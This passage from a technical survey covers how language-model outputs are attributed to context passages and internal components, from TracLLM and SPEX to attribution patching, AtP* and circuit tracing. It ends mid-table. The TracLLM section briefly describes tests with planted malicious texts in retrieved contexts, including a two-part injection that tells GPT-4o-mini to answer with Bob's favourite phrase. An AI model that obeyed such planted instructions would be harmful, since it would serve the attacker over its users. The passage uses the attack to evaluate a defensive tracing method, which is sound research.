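An adaptive search uses early results to choose later masks. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses such a search to find the K passages that contributed most to an output. It divides the context into more than K groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage.

For 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and then scores at most ten groups in each of five further rounds. It therefore computes at most 58 group scores instead of 200 passage scores. If each score is a Shapley value estimated from 20 random orders, the search takes up to about 1,160 runs over six rounds, while scoring every passage directly takes about 4,000 runs in one round.

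Using Shapley values to score the groups also makes the search less vulnerable to redundancy. In the example with copies at sources 5 and 40, each half of the prompt gets a Shapley value of ½, so a search that keeps two groups keeps both copies. Wang and colleagues prove that their search finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases: when the output appears only if all of those passages are present, and when any one of them is enough to produce it. The proof requires exact Shapley values and a K at least as large as the number of responsible passages.

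TracLLM combines three ways of scoring groups: Shapley values, leave-one-out, and the probability of the output when a group is the only context. It keeps the highest of the three scores for each passage. For Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of a group's measured effects, because a passage that completes an argument has little effect when it is added before the other half of the argument.

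Wang and colleagues tested the search by planting malicious text, so they knew which passages were responsible. They split MuSiQue's documents, which are about 11,000 words long, into 100-word passages. Each Natural Questions example has 50 retrieved texts. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with five planted texts and five passages returned. Precision is the share of returned passages that contained planted text.

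| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue seconds | Natural Questions precision | Natural Questions seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.89 | 304 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

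TracLLM matched the 20-order Shapley estimate in a quarter to a half of the time. The speedup grew with input length, reaching a factor of 18 at 40,000 words. TracLLM took longer than leave-one-out, but leave-one-out was almost useless here because removing one planted text left the other four in place.

Running the model on each passage alone was about 100 times faster than TracLLM on MuSiQue. It was also just as precise, because each planted text could produce the output by itself. The method failed when the attack needed two texts together. In one such test on GPT-4o-mini, one planted text stated Bob's favourite phrase and another told the model to answer with it. Testing each passage alone found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

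#### From paragraphs to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the structure of language. Its framework, MExGen, first scores large units such as paragraphs or sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. The other units stay whole, so one round can score words from one sentence alongside other complete sentences.

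Its regression method, C-LIME, uses 5 or 10 runs per unit. At 5 runs per unit, scoring every word in 20 sentences of 50 words each would take 5,000 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 100 runs. If the search then splits two of them into words, the second round has 100 words and 18 sentences to score, which takes 590 runs and brings the total to 690.

C-LIME also removes only a few units at a time, to keep the masked prompts close to the original. Its scores are therefore closer to leave-one-out scores than ContextCite's are, and they share leave-one-out's weakness with redundant sources. If C-LIME removed two of 64 units at a time, only one of the 2,016 possible pairs would contain both copies of a repeated fact.

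MExGen can work with models that return only text, but it must then generate a new response for every mask and measure how similar each one is to the original. In tests on summarisation and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found MExGen's scores more faithful than the available alternatives, including rankings that models such as DeepSeek-V3 gave when asked to explain their own answers. Some of the text-only measures gave scores close to those based on log-probabilities.

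### When sources work together

Separate scores can't show that two sources matter only in combination. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the praise comes from "never" and "fails" together. The interaction between two sources is their joint effect minus the sum of their effects when each is added alone. Redundant sources have a negative interaction because their joint effect is smaller than that sum.

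With 100 sources there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so a method can't test every combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on most interactions being close to zero. Its masks sort all possible interactions into 256 groups, and do this three times with different random assignments. Many groups then contain only one large interaction. Further masks identify that interaction using an error-correcting code, of the kind that protects data sent over noisy channels. The algorithm subtracts the interactions it has found and tries the other groups again. This extends the binary masks from the 64-source example to cases with many important sources and noisy measurements.

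SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so it needs only one round of runs. The number of masks grows with the logarithm of the number of sources, so going from 100 sources to 1,000 takes only 1.5 times as many runs. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's output on random masks that the fitted function explains. On long inputs, SPEX improved on single-source methods by up to about 20%. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the interactions aren't sparse.

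However, the starting number of runs is high, at about 20,000 for 100 sources. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced it about tenfold by using another regularity. When a group of sources had a large interaction, the smaller groups inside it usually did too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one source from a large interaction also had interactions among the largest. Boosted decision trees, which build up combinations one source at a time, learn this pattern well. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the results of random masks and extracts the interactions from the trees.

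Butler and colleagues tested between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks for n sources, or about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 sources. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average. LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew, because a linear model cannot represent interactions. Leave-one-out needs only 101 runs for 100 sources, far fewer than 1,300, so these methods are worthwhile only when the combinations themselves are of interest or when single scores poorly predict the effects of removals.

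*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for the trees' mistakes. Shapley and Banzhaf scores are linear in the function they are computed for, so the true function's scores equal the trees' scores plus the scores of the difference between the two functions. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, computes the trees' scores exactly and estimates the scores of the difference from the runs it already has. On 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method, KernelSHAP-IQ, with both small and large numbers of runs.

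The correction reliably improves scores for single sources, but it can make scores for larger groups worse. For groups of up to k sources, the random error grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 sources. Like LASSO, fitting trees is not a linear operation, so the fits for separate tokens need not add up to the fit for the whole response, although they can all share the same runs.

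*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also provides newer evidence that interactions in language models are sparse. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce a model's output on every possible masked input. Checking every mask is feasible only with few sources, so this evidence is weaker for long prompts.

### Replacing runs with gradients or attention

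The methods so far use only the model's outputs, but gradients can reduce the number of runs further. Liaw and colleagues give each source a variable that controls how much attention to it is masked, from 0 (present) to 1 (removed). A source's leave-one-out score is the change in the model's output when only that source's variable goes from 0 to 1. A Taylor series breaks this change into a slope, a curvature and higher terms. One backward pass gives the slopes for all sources exactly.

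To estimate each source's curvature, the algorithm moves all the dials at once in a random direction and differentiates again. The result for each source mixes its own curvature with its interactions with other sources. Multiplying each result by that source's random movement and averaging over several directions cancels the interactions. The algorithm then runs a second round, in which it individually measures the sources with the most uncertain estimates.

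The number of calls needed for an error of ε grows as √(log(1/ε)) / ε, regardless of the number of sources. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass because it also computes higher derivatives. The experiments used a small retrieval task and a model with 1 billion parameters, so the practical reduction in computation on large models is uncertain.

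Another option is to do the masked runs once, during training, and reuse what they show. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method called AT2 that predicts the effects of removals from attention weights:

scoreᵢ = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from the response to source i in head h)

The sum runs over every attention head in every layer. A plain average over the heads works well for some models and badly for others, because heads have different functions. AT2 instead learns a coefficient θₕ for each head, choosing the values that best predict the results of random masks on a set of training examples.

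Training used 2,000 examples with 32 masks each, or 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then requires no masked runs and takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. After about 2,000 responses, the total compute, including training, is lower than that of running 32 new masks per response. The method averages attention over the response tokens, so once the coefficients are fixed, the score for a span is exactly the average of the scores for its tokens.

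The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four context datasets, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, on two datasets where the sources included the model's own reasoning. Each dataset supplied 400 examples. AT2 performed about as well as a regression fitted separately to each response with many masks, and much better than gradient norms. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. But the coefficients are specific to one model, so a new model needs its own training runs. AT2 also can't explain a model whose attention weights can't be accessed.

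## Scoring all internal components at once

Attention heads, neurons and other internal components can be scored the same way as sentences, but there are far more of them. Measuring each one's effect separately can take billions of forward passes. A gradient estimate needs only three passes, but it is wrong for some of the components that matter most.

### Activation patching

Most language models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the answer becomes "John". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Activation patching uses such a pair of prompts to find the components responsible for the answer:

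1. Run the model on the altered prompt (the reference prompt) and store the activations, which are the values that its components output.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Record how much the target changed, for example the log-probability of "Mary".

If a is the component's activation on the original prompt and a′ is its activation on the reference prompt, then

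score = F(original prompt, with a replaced by a′) − F(original prompt)

Because the prompts differ in one word, the score picks out components that carry information about that word, not those that do the same thing on both prompts, such as recognising that the sentence needs a name.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) inserts an activation from the reference run into the run on the original prompt, which tests whether the answer depends on that component. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda) does the reverse, which tests whether one component is enough to restore the answer.

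Each score needs its own forward pass, and a component usually needs a separate score at every token position. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. On the machine assumed earlier, which sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, each pass would take about 1.4 seconds and all of them about 120 years. Averaging over many prompt pairs would multiply that time by the number of pairs.

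### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching estimates all of these scores from the slope of the target. Write the change in a component's activation as δ = a′ − a. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

F(a + δ) ≈ F(a) + δ · ∂F/∂a

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Subtracting F(a) leaves the estimated score:

score ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

A forward pass on the reference prompt gives the activation a′ for every component. A forward pass on the original prompt gives every a, and a backward pass from the target gives the gradient at every component. All the patches start from the same unaltered run, so they can share these three passes. The calculation is gradient times input, with activations as the inputs and the reference run as the baseline.

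If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the total equals four forward passes, or about six seconds in the Chinchilla example. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold reduction for scoring every attention head at every position. Nanda acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a careful search could patch whole layers first and split only the important ones.

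The estimates are linear in the target, so one backward pass also covers the summed log-probability of a longer response. Scores also add up within a layer, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. They don't add up across layers, because an early head's score already includes its effect through later heads.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream. The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output, so replacing it at one position changes nearly everything the model has computed there. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) later also found this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model, where the median error was 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream.

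### Scores for connections

Researchers often want to know which components pass information to which others. Patching one connection, or edge, means changing what a later component receives from an earlier one while keeping its other inputs the same. Measuring the effect of every edge directly takes a separate forward pass for each one.

The gradient version splits into two parts. Let Δr be the change that the earlier component's patch makes to the residual stream, and let g be the gradient of the target with respect to the later component's input, counting only the route through that component. Then

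edge score ≈ Δr · g

For example, suppose a patch changes a head's contribution by Δr = (2, −1), and two later heads have gradients (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.4). The edge scores are 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8. Patching the first head therefore raises the target through one later head and lowers it through the other.

Since Δr depends only on the earlier component and g only on the later one, the same three passes supply both for every edge, leaving only the products to compute. Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges of a GPT-2 graph on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. Direct patching would have taken over three million forward passes.

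The number of products grows with the square of the number of components, so computing them eventually takes more work than the passes. Kramár and colleagues found that this already happens in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, even when each feed-forward layer counts as one component. Treating each neuron as a component is much harder. In a 32-layer model of standard proportions, a full table of neuron-to-neuron weights would be 31 times as large as the feed-forward weights.

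### Where the slope misleads

A sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its value is 0.98 at an input of 4 and 0.50 at 0, so a patch from 4 to 0 changes the output by −0.48. The curve is nearly flat at 4, with a slope of only 0.0177. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the input change of −4 and estimates an output change of −0.07, about a seventh of the true value.

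Attention behaves this way. When only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its match with the query, shifted by an amount that depends on the other keys. A head that gives 98% of its attention to one token can therefore seem insensitive to that token's key, even though a different key would move the head's attention elsewhere. In tests on the Pythia models, Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives, where an important key or query had a low estimated score.

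They also found that cancellation can cause false negatives. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can oppose each other. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

### The repairs in AtP*

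Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, has a separate repair for each problem.

To handle saturated attention, AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then uses the gradient for the rest of the network. In the sigmoid example, it would calculate the change of −0.48 in the attention weight and multiply it by the target's sensitivity to that weight.

Doing this directly for all keys takes compute that grows with T³, because each of T keys can affect the attention of T queries, and each query has T weights. But changing one key leaves the proportions among that query's other weights the same, so one scaling factor per key and query is enough. The compute then grows with T², and the repair for all queries and keys takes less than two forward passes.

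The second repair, GradDrop, addresses cancelling effects. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides the sum by the number of layers minus one.

In the cancellation example, suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is (1.00 + 0 + 0.10) / 11 = 0.10. This equals the true effect only because of the numbers chosen here, but it is ten times the original estimate, so the component is no longer easy to overlook.

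GradDrop needs L extra backward passes for a model with L layers, however many components the model has. If the software reuses intermediate results, the extra compute is equivalent to about half that many passes. Because GradDrop uses absolute values, its scores are not linear in the target.

### Checking the top candidates

Kramár and colleagues run activation patching on components in order of estimated score, starting with the highest. This removes false positives, using one forward pass for each. False negatives are more serious, because the search may stop before it reaches them.

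The AtP* paper compares methods by counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects, including the work of making the estimates. Attribution patching beat every alternative tested, including patching random sets, patching fixed blocks and searching through a hierarchy of blocks. AtP* was even better at avoiding false negatives. The paper recommends full AtP* for a single prompt pair. When averaging over many pairs, it recommends only the attention repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

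They also provide a way to bound the effect of any component the search has missed. This method sets aside the top candidates and patches random sets of the remaining components. For each component, it compares the average effect of the sets that contain it with that of the sets that don't. A statistical test then uses these differences to put an upper limit on the effect of any missed component at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. The bound assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up.

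### A correction for curvature

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched component. The next term of the Taylor expansion measures it:

true change = δ · ∂F/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to the component's activation. If the activation is a single number, the extra term is half the second derivative times δ². Software can compute Hδ without building H, by taking the dot product of the gradient and δ and differentiating the result, which requires one more backward pass.

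When the change is large, one correction may not be enough. The multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps and computes a new slope and curvature at the start of each. Its error bound falls in proportion to 1/K². In the sigmoid example the results are:

| Estimate | Change |
|---|---|
| Slope only | −0.071 |
| Slope and curvature, one step | −0.207 |
| Slope and curvature, two steps | −0.439 |
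| Slope and curvature, five steps | −0.481 |
| True value | −0.482 |

The diagnosis is compatible with AtP*, whose attention repair targets the function immediately after a key or query, because Zhang and Wang scored the outputs of heads and neurons instead. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction, so a local repair that works for keys can fail elsewhere.

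#### What the correction achieved

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with real patching on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error on the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true scores. In the factual task, the model predicts the next word of a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
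|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The correction can change which heads seem to matter. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th under attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

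On Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error because the patch was too large for the expansion. Five steps reduced the error to 18%, but further refinement may not help much. Integrated gradients, applied here to one head at a time, should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, yet its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. On the Gemma task, the two refined methods agree closely with each other but miss the measured effects by about 40%. Curvature probably isn't the main cause of the remaining error.

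#### Why one pass may not correct every head

The formula's correction covers one component at a time, so it needs a separate second backward pass for each of Llama's 1,024 heads. In an appendix, Zhang and Wang instead describe moving all the components together and computing every correction from a single Hessian product. This is much faster, but each correction then mixes the component's own curvature with its interactions with other components.

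The function F = ab shows the problem. If patching increases a and b by 1 each, patching either one alone changes F by exactly the amount the slope predicts, so both corrections should be 0. But the joint calculation gives each a correction of ½. Liaw and colleagues' method for input sources handles the same problem by averaging over random directions, which takes more passes.

The reported speed advantage depends on processing the heads together, which risks mixing their effects. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama, because 10 steps for each head means 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Five correction steps also take 10 backward passes, so running them separately for each head would also require 10,240 per prompt.

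#### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag doubtful estimates:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∂F/∂a|

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the name. The sigmoid example scores 1.9 because the correction is nearly twice as large as the estimate. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates had errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

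One proposal is to screen all components with attribution patching, flag the unreliable ones and correct only those. On GPT-2, this reportedly gives 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the computation. But the numerator of the reliability score is the size of the one-step correction. Anyone who has computed the score can apply that correction with a single addition, so flagging saves nothing at this stage. Flagging is more useful for choosing which components should get several correction steps or a real patch.

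### Doing without a reference prompt

Some questions have no natural reference prompt. For these, *Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues) offers a method that needs only one forward and one backward pass, both on the original prompt. The paper also appears under a newer title, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026).

Dual Path Attribution targets the logit of one token, which is the dot product of the model's final vector with a fixed vector for that token. It carries this fixed vector backward through the layers. At each layer, it uses the activations recorded in the forward pass to compute which direction in the residual stream would raise that logit. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction at that point.

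The two paths in Dual Path Attribution are content and control. In many recent models, a feed-forward neuron multiplies a content value by a gate that controls how much of it passes. If the gate is 2 and the content is 3, the output is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would give each a score of 6, for a total of 12. Dual Path Attribution gives each path half weight, so each scores 3 and the total matches the output. For the gate's nonlinear function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the tangent slope, much like DeltaTrace's secant slopes with zero as the reference.

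Attention has a content path through the values and control paths through the queries and keys. The method gives the content path half the weight and the queries and keys a quarter each. Its linear approximation of the attention weights loses some of the total, so the scores don't satisfy completeness.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the component scores on Llama-3.1-8B by setting high-scoring components to zero and, separately, by keeping only those components. If the ranking is good, the answer's probability should fall quickly in the first test and recover quickly in the second. The table combines the results of both tests, and higher values are better.

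| Ranking method | Factual statements | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Path Attribution | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attention heads by size of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

Dual Path Attribution beat attribution patching on both tasks, but only narrowly on IOI, where simply ranking heads by the size of their activations did better than either. Jantsch and colleagues note that their method found the most important components earlier in the ranking. It did worse further down, partly because it explains a logit rather than a probability and so misses components that suppress competing answers.

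They also compared it with real activation patching of all 1,024 heads on 200 IOI examples. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mostly because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was close to arbitrary.

On questions about longer passages, Dual Path Attribution took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371, about 42 times as long. Attribution patching should be nearly as fast as Dual Path Attribution, since it needs only one more forward pass. The main practical advantage of Dual Path Attribution over attribution patching is that nobody has to design a second prompt.

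However, a component can contribute heavily on every prompt and still have little to do with the task being studied. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces contributions through GPT-2 from a single forward pass, holding attention weights and neuron activations fixed. Components in the first layer scored highly whether or not the prompt contained the IOI task, and only a comparison with control prompts separated them from the task's known components. When the task was absent, the known components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first layer barely changed.

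### Why feature graphs need many backward passes

A neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers score features instead. Features often come from a transcoder, an extra network trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input. The transcoder has many more units than the block's input has entries, often 32 times as many, but only a few are active at once. Each unit is a feature that ideally represents one concept, such as Texas.

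An attribution graph shows how features lead to an answer. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens, and error nodes for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), builds these graphs with a method that Anthropic researchers developed.

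The graph shows how features contribute to the answer and how earlier features contribute to later ones, so every feature is both a source and a target. Since each target needs its own backward pass, a graph with thousands of features needs thousands of passes.

Attribution patching needs only one backward pass for all edges because it treats attention heads as components, so a direct edge runs only along the residual stream and takes one dot product to compute. In a transcoder graph, attention heads usually aren't nodes, so an edge between features at different positions has to include every route through the heads between them. These routes differ for each target feature.

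#### Making the effects linear

Changing a feature in a real model can also change where attention goes, how strongly a layer rescales its input and which later neurons are active. To remove these complications, circuit tracing fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the forward pass, and stops gradients at the outputs of the feed-forward blocks so an edge doesn't include effects passing through other features. The remaining operations are all weighted sums.

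*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the score of an edge from source s to target t as

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source feature's activation. The weight w(s→t) combines the vector that the source writes, the frozen network between the two features and the vector that the target reads.

Suppose a feature at the word "Dallas" has an activation of 3. It connects to a second feature at a later position through an attention head with a fixed weight of 0.6, and the other weights along the route multiply to 0.5. The edge score is 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the first feature's activation fell to 0, the second feature's input would fall by exactly 0.9 in the frozen network. In the real model, the attention weight might also change, and the score does not include the effect of that change.

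The target is the feature's value before its activation function, which sets negative values to zero. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, uses the same target because this value is an exact sum of contributions and is still informative when the feature is inactive.

#### Building a graph with circuit-tracer

The procedure has four main steps:

1. Run the model once on the prompt and record the active features, attention weights and normalisation factors.
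2. Choose the output tokens to explain. The default is the 10 most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.
3. Run a backward pass from each chosen token and feature through the frozen network. Each pass fills in one target's incoming edges.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer, because the full graph is too dense to read.

According to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the default settings allow up to 7,500 feature nodes and process backward passes in batches of 256. A graph at that limit with 10 output tokens needs 7,510 backward passes. This takes 31 calls if features and output tokens are in separate batches.

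The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length. Without a limit, doubling the prompt would double the number of backward passes and quadruple the number of possible edges. At 7,500 features, the table of feature pairs has about 56 million entries.

Memory is also a problem because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself. The library keeps part of each transcoder on disk and loads it only when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for a model with 2 billion parameters and up to 40 GB for larger ones. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

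Other projects reduce computing time in different ways. *ADAG* (2026), which describes attribution graphs automatically, stores the forward pass for reuse, batches its gradient calculations and spreads examples over several processors. *DifFRACT* limits each graph to 1,000 backward passes and uses them for the features that a greedy search selects. Even so, one graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU.

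#### What the graph leaves out

Fixing the attention weights makes the edges exact only for the frozen network. The graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. Hanna and colleagues also warn that if much of the effect passes through error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

Intervening on the features tests whether the graph describes the real model. Given the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-2 (2B) answers "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas. Hanna and colleagues multiplied these features by −4 and added features for California at 10 times their usual strength. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, with a probability of 30%. This supports the idea that the model first identifies the state and then its capital, although changes this large provide little evidence about whether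 individual edge scores are the right size.

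## Explaining predictions at every time step of a data stream

A monitoring model makes a new prediction each time new data arrive. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) studies a hospital model that uses the last 48 hours of 32 measurements to estimate the risk that a patient will die within 24 hours. After an hour, the 48-hour window moves forward by one hour and the model predicts again.

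Each reading is used in up to 48 predictions and needs a separate score for each. A stream of 1,000 windows therefore has 1,000 × 48 × 32 scores, or about 1.5 million. This number grows in proportion to the length of the stream because the window has a fixed length. If the model instead takes the whole history as input, as the intensive-care model of Yadav and Subbian does, prediction t depends on t time steps, and T predictions have T(T + 1)/2 pairs of a time step and a prediction. Doubling the stream then roughly quadruples the number of scores.

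The resulting maps can also be hard to use. Yadav and Subbian compared maps for consecutive predictions, five minutes apart, in two patients who were already in circulatory failure. Maps from gradient and removal methods changed sharply from one prediction to the next, although the patients' condition was unlikely to have changed much. It was also unclear how to combine maps from different steps.

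### Many context lengths from one pass

A causal language model predicts at every position in its window, each time using a different amount of context. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2022) uses these predictions to measure how a prediction changes as the model sees more of the preceding text.

Suppose a text has five tokens and the window holds three. The table shows how many tokens of context each run provides for the prediction made after each token.

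| Run on | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | After token 4 | After token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Tokens 2 to 4 | | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Tokens 3 to 5 | | | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The column for token 3 has entries for all three context lengths, although no run was devoted to that token. Sliding the window one token at a time fills the whole table with one run per token. Cífka and Liutkus used 20,672 tokens of text and contexts of up to 1,023 tokens. Computing each entry separately would have taken about 21 million runs per model, while the sliding window took about 20,700. The number of tokens processed falls by a factor of only about 512, because the separate runs would have been half as long on average as the window.

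To turn these predictions into scores, let D(c) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction from the longest context and the prediction from only the last c tokens. It measures how much information the shorter context loses:

D(c) = Σ over words w of p_max(w) × log[p_max(w) / p_c(w)]

The score of the token at distance c is the drop in this divergence when that token enters the context:

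score = D(c − 1) − D(c)

If adding "owl" lowers the divergence from 1.5 to 0.4, "owl" scores 1.1. In one of the paper's examples, an owl flies into a dining room, and a man then explains that his wife is "mortally afraid of birds". Some of the largest drops in divergence for the prediction of "birds" come when "owl" and "swoop" are added to the context.

These scores add tokens in a single order, from nearest to farthest, whereas Shapley values average over all orders. If a passage states the same fact twice, the copy nearer to the prediction tends to get the credit. A high score therefore means a token contributes something beyond the text after it, which makes the method useful for finding long-range dependencies. For a text that fits in one window, leave-one-out with teacher forcing also takes about one run per token, so neither method clearly needs fewer runs.

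The windows overlap almost completely, but each new one drops the previous window's first token, so the software can't reuse the keys and values stored for later tokens. Sliding-window monitors have the same problem when later internal values depend on the oldest reading.

Moving the window k tokens at a time cuts the computation by a factor of k, but the scores then cover blocks of k context tokens instead of single tokens. The full method still takes a lot of computation. Cífka and Liutkus used 318 core-days of processor time, including debugging and discarded runs, to test two GPT-2 models and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The method also requires a model that can handle input that starts anywhere in a document. GPT-style models usually can, because their training texts are cut at arbitrary points.

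### Explaining a change by subtraction

In monitoring, the change in a prediction often matters more than its level. A predicted sepsis risk of 75% is good news if it was 90% an hour ago and bad news if it was 50%. Kim and colleagues therefore explain the difference between two predictions.

Their general method defines a new function over all the readings in either window:

g = f(window ending at T₂) − f(window ending at T₁)

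Any attribution method that works on f can then explain g, sometimes after small adjustments. But each pair of times needs a new calculation, and each evaluation of g runs the model on both windows.

Some methods can skip this. Let Aₜ be the map of scores for the prediction at time t, with zeros for readings outside its window. Integrated gradients is linear in the target, so the scores for g are the scores for its first term minus the scores for its second:

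A(T₁ → T₂) = A(T₂) − A(T₁)

This holds because the combined calculation follows a straight line from the baseline to the input over the combined readings, and within each window that line is the same one an explanation of that window alone would follow. Each gradient in the combined calculation is therefore the difference between two gradients that the single-step explanations already use.

Besides linearity, the rule requires a fixed baseline, meaning that a reading has the same baseline value in both windows. A baseline of zeros works, as does one average per sensor. A baseline that varies with position in the window doesn't, because each reading moves one place toward the start at every step. GradientSHAP draws baselines at random, so Kim and colleagues use the same baseline for both runs before subtracting one result from the other.

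The two maps must also explain the same class. Kim and colleagues choose the class whose probability rose most, and this class can differ from pair to pair. With two classes, one stored map per step is enough, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the scores for one class are the negatives of the scores for the other. A model with seven classes needs six stored maps per step, and the seventh can be computed from them.

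#### Keeping the readings aligned

Subtraction has to match readings by the time they were taken, not by their position in the window. Consider a model that reads three values from one sensor and multiplies them by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, from oldest to newest. The readings at steps 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The prediction falls from 0.8 at step 4 to 0.3 at step 5. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

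| Reading | Score at step 4 | Score at step 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | outside the window | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | outside the window | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

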